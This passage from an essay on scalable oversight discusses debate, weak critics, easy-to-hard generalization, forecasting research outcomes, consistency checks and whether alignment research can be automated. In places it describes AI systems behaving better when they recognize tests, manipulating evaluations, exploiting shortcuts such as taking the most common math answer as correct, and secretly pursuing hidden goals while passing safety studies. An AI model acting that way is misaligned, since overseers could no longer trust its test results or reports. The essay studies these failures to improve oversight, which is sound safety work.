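This is encouraging for code but less so for research plans, where an objection may be as hard to check as the plan. Preference training can also make wrong answers more persuasive, so a critic trained that way might mislead the judge.

Debate may help people more than it helps AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both on debates about scientific and technological discoveries. People, especially those who had been less confident, corrected their judgments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

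A critic can be weaker than the model it criticizes and still be useful. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revised its answers after reading a weaker model's comments, and its accuracy rose from 71.7 to 75 percent, the equivalent of two more problems in 60. This is consistent with the result on debate, because a strong model can ignore bad advice more easily than a weak judge can. The quality of the criticism still mattered, since with the worst critiques and many attempts per problem, the strong model scored slightly lower than it did without a critic.

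Researchers can train critics directly on tasks that have an answer key. *Critique-RL* (2025) first rewards a critic for telling right answers from wrong ones, then for comments that help another model improve its answer. The trained critics also did better on tasks they hadn't practiced.

### Training on easy cases to judge hard ones

Overseers often get good feedback only on easy cases. People can check a two-page report in an afternoon, but they may never fully check a 500-page one. Training on short reports would be enough if the skill carried over to long ones.

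Training on easily checked tasks sometimes improves performance on harder ones. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models on code faults that ordinary software can detect, then tested them on harder faults that people had collected by hand. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers improved detection of the harder faults.

The benefit of training on easy cases shrinks as the hard cases get harder. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted problems into ten levels of difficulty and found that training on one level helped less with more distant levels. A change of form can matter more than a change of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most ways of training on easier planning problems improved performance on harder ones, but training brought almost no benefit or made performance worse when the test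 presented the same procedures in a different form.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) argues for training on the hardest cases available. On a difficult mathematics exam with only 15 questions, a model trained on hard problems scored 40 percent, one question more than a model trained on easy problems, which scored 33 percent.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests using easy cases to decide how far to trust a model on hard ones. If people can judge problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on both levels will cope with level 3. This inference is safe only if the step from 2 to 3 is no bigger than the step from 1 to 2, which is hard to know when nobody can judge level 3. Carlsmith acknowledges that it also fails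 if the model deliberately manipulates the test.

### A full example: will a research plan pay off?

Research plans are a good example because feedback on them is naturally poor but can be partly improved. A researcher may finish only a few dozen projects in a career, each taking months, and nobody learns what the rejected plans would have shown.

Whether an idea "pays off" is too vague to score, so Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two ideas for the same goal would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the answers from published papers, dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and paid people to correct the labels. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels that reviewers found fell from 11 to 2.5 percent. The label is clear, but it doesn't measure whether the goal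 was worth pursuing.

The researchers used backtesting to remove the delay in feedback. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 1, 2024, when the model's original training data ended. The model could search only for related papers from before that date.

Accuracy rose from 52 to 77 percent, so the results of AI experiments are at least that predictable. Part of the gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment. The researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the model's prediction as wrong if its choice changed. Random guessing would therefore score 25 percent, not 50. An untrained model that made the same choice both times on 70 percent of pairs, and was right on 74 percent of those, would score 52 percent. A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast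 Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained a much smaller model on a similar task and raised its accuracy from 20 to 77 percent. A starting score so far below 50 also suggests that lack of knowledge was not the untrained model's only problem.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right on 29, the majority vote of five experts on 22, and the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, on 27. With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the system's lead, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

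Researchers tend to publish ideas that worked, so published papers are a filtered sample. A model could do well on them by picking the newer idea or the one with the more impressive description. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the model to choose them. On a small set of unpublished ideas, however, accuracy was 64 percent, well below the 77 percent on published ones. We would expect such a drop if published and unpublished research differ, but the set was too small to be sure.

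Experimenters' own records avoid this filter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results from experiments on AI systems, including some where a change made the system worse. They gave a language model some of these records and asked it to predict the results of other experiments. Past records from the same setting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

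Giving the model more cases helped much more than having it reason longer. In one setting, raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. This suggests that the model had lacked cases. The model read the records but wasn't trained on them, so the study doesn't directly show what training on them would do.

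**Testing the prediction.** The checks predict that more training on complete records will keep improving this judgment. A laboratory could test that as follows.

1. Collect pairs of ideas from its own records, failures included.
2. Train copies of a model on 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 pairs.
3. Ask each copy, and the laboratory's researchers, to predict 1,000 comparisons that nobody has run.
4. Run all of them, including the ideas that everyone expects to fail.
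5. Compare the copies with one another, with the researchers, and with a simple rule such as "pick the newer idea".

The prediction would be wrong if the copy trained on 6,000 pairs were no more accurate than the one trained on 1,500, or beat the simple rule by less than five percentage points. At around 65 percent accuracy, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so luck alone would rarely produce a five-point lead.

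A flat result could also mean that the outcomes were too random to predict any better. To check this, the laboratory could run some comparisons twice. If the winner changed in 20 percent of the repeats and all comparisons were equally noisy, the highest possible accuracy would be about 89 percent. A model stuck at 65 percent would then be well below that limit. Repeating comparisons would be expensive, since the experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection took an average of 65 hours on a high-end AI chip.

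### Behavior after release and stated values

Usage records soon show how a released model behaves in common situations. A developer with several releases a year could train forecasters, human or AI, to predict those records from test results. Rare harm is much harder to learn about. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. In a service with ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, though it might go unnoticed.

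A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. *Alignment is not solved* (Jan Leike, 2026) describes Anthropic's audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior in another and a third judges the result. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognizing tests. After Anthropic removed that data, the model recognized tests less often but behaved better in them, so better test recognition can't explain the improvement.

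Judging whether a model's stated values guide its conduct is harder still. A model that says it values honesty and behaves honestly in every test may have learned the statement and the behavior separately. If so, it could act dishonestly in a new situation while still saying it values honesty. This is a practical worry because much alignment training transfers poorly. Researchers can create labeled cases by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking others to find it. The labels are exact, but, as with planted errors, an objective that researchers put there on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

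### Consistency tests

Even if nobody knows the right answer, overseers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports faults found this way in three fields. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would rise and fall over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

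Inconsistent answers can show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a new AI system will deceive its users and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that it won't. These add up to 120 percent instead of 100, so at least one must be off by 10 points or more, whatever the true probability is.

Passing the test proves much less. A model that answered 50 percent to both questions would be perfectly consistent and might know nothing.

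Asking the same question several times is the simplest consistency test. Venkat and Anjali asked a model each database question five times and counted how many answers agreed with the one shown to the user. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On the same measure, the software's original confidence score, which combined agreement with many other checks, reached 57 percent.

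Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of someone who asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious method, counting the rows that name the state in the location column, gives 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago. A model that doesn't know this will probably answer 2 all five times. Adding an answer from another developer's model made agreement somewhat more informative, but that model might count the same column.

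A model trained to pass consistency tests may learn to repeat its errors consistently, and the tests would then no longer reveal them.

### Can anyone judge conceptual alignment research?

AI systems are starting to do alignment research themselves, so people will have to judge whether that research is any good. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it:

- **"Number-go-up" research** aims to improve a clear measure, such as a benchmark score.
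- **Normal science** relies on experiments or mathematics, though people still have to interpret the results.
- **Conceptual research** offers neither at the time someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on what could go wrong with AI systems that don't exist yet. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual research. Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI helps those people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training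 data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach them.

Leike makes the best case for optimism. He argues that researchers can already measure progress on much of alignment, and that the remaining judgments take up only a small part of their time. A model with poor research taste can make up for it by trying many ideas, keeping the ones that work and repeating the most interesting experiments. People should also be able to follow the work of an AI researcher about as good as they are.

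An experiment at Anthropic supports part of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

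However, when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it gained only half a point, which could be noise. The agents also exploited shortcuts, such as assuming that the most common answer to a math problem was correct. And the researchers had chosen a problem with a clear score, so the agents' success is weak evidence about problems without one.

The strongest case on the other side comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research done by AI could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Developers can't safely test a powerful model where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on safer tests and judge how much those reveal. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves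 the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a mistake about whether a powerful model is safe might go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence that shares an assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goal, and the model passes ten safety studies. A safe model has an 80 percent chance of passing each study, and a dangerous one has a 40 percent chance. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, a dangerous model is as likely to pass each study as a safe one. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 9 percent, even though every study reported its result correctly.

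The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and doesn't really know why. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The two sides disagree about how much depends on judgments that nobody can check.

A LessWrong forum commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. This could support either side. If AI becomes good at biology, it will have learned some conceptual thinking. But experimental alignment research would then also involve conceptual judgments that its experiments don't test.

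The optimists have the better argument about research that ends in a measurable result, which may be most of the work. Their argument is weaker than the pessimists' on deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release, because whoever decides has to combine all the uncertain judgments and may not get a second try.

Backtesting could narrow the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. Researchers could do the same with conceptual arguments that experiments have since settled, such as early predictions about deceptive AI. If training on older arguments made judges more accurate about newer ones, the pessimists' case would be weaker. But the pessimists worry most about arguments that experiments can't settle, and this test would leave those out.
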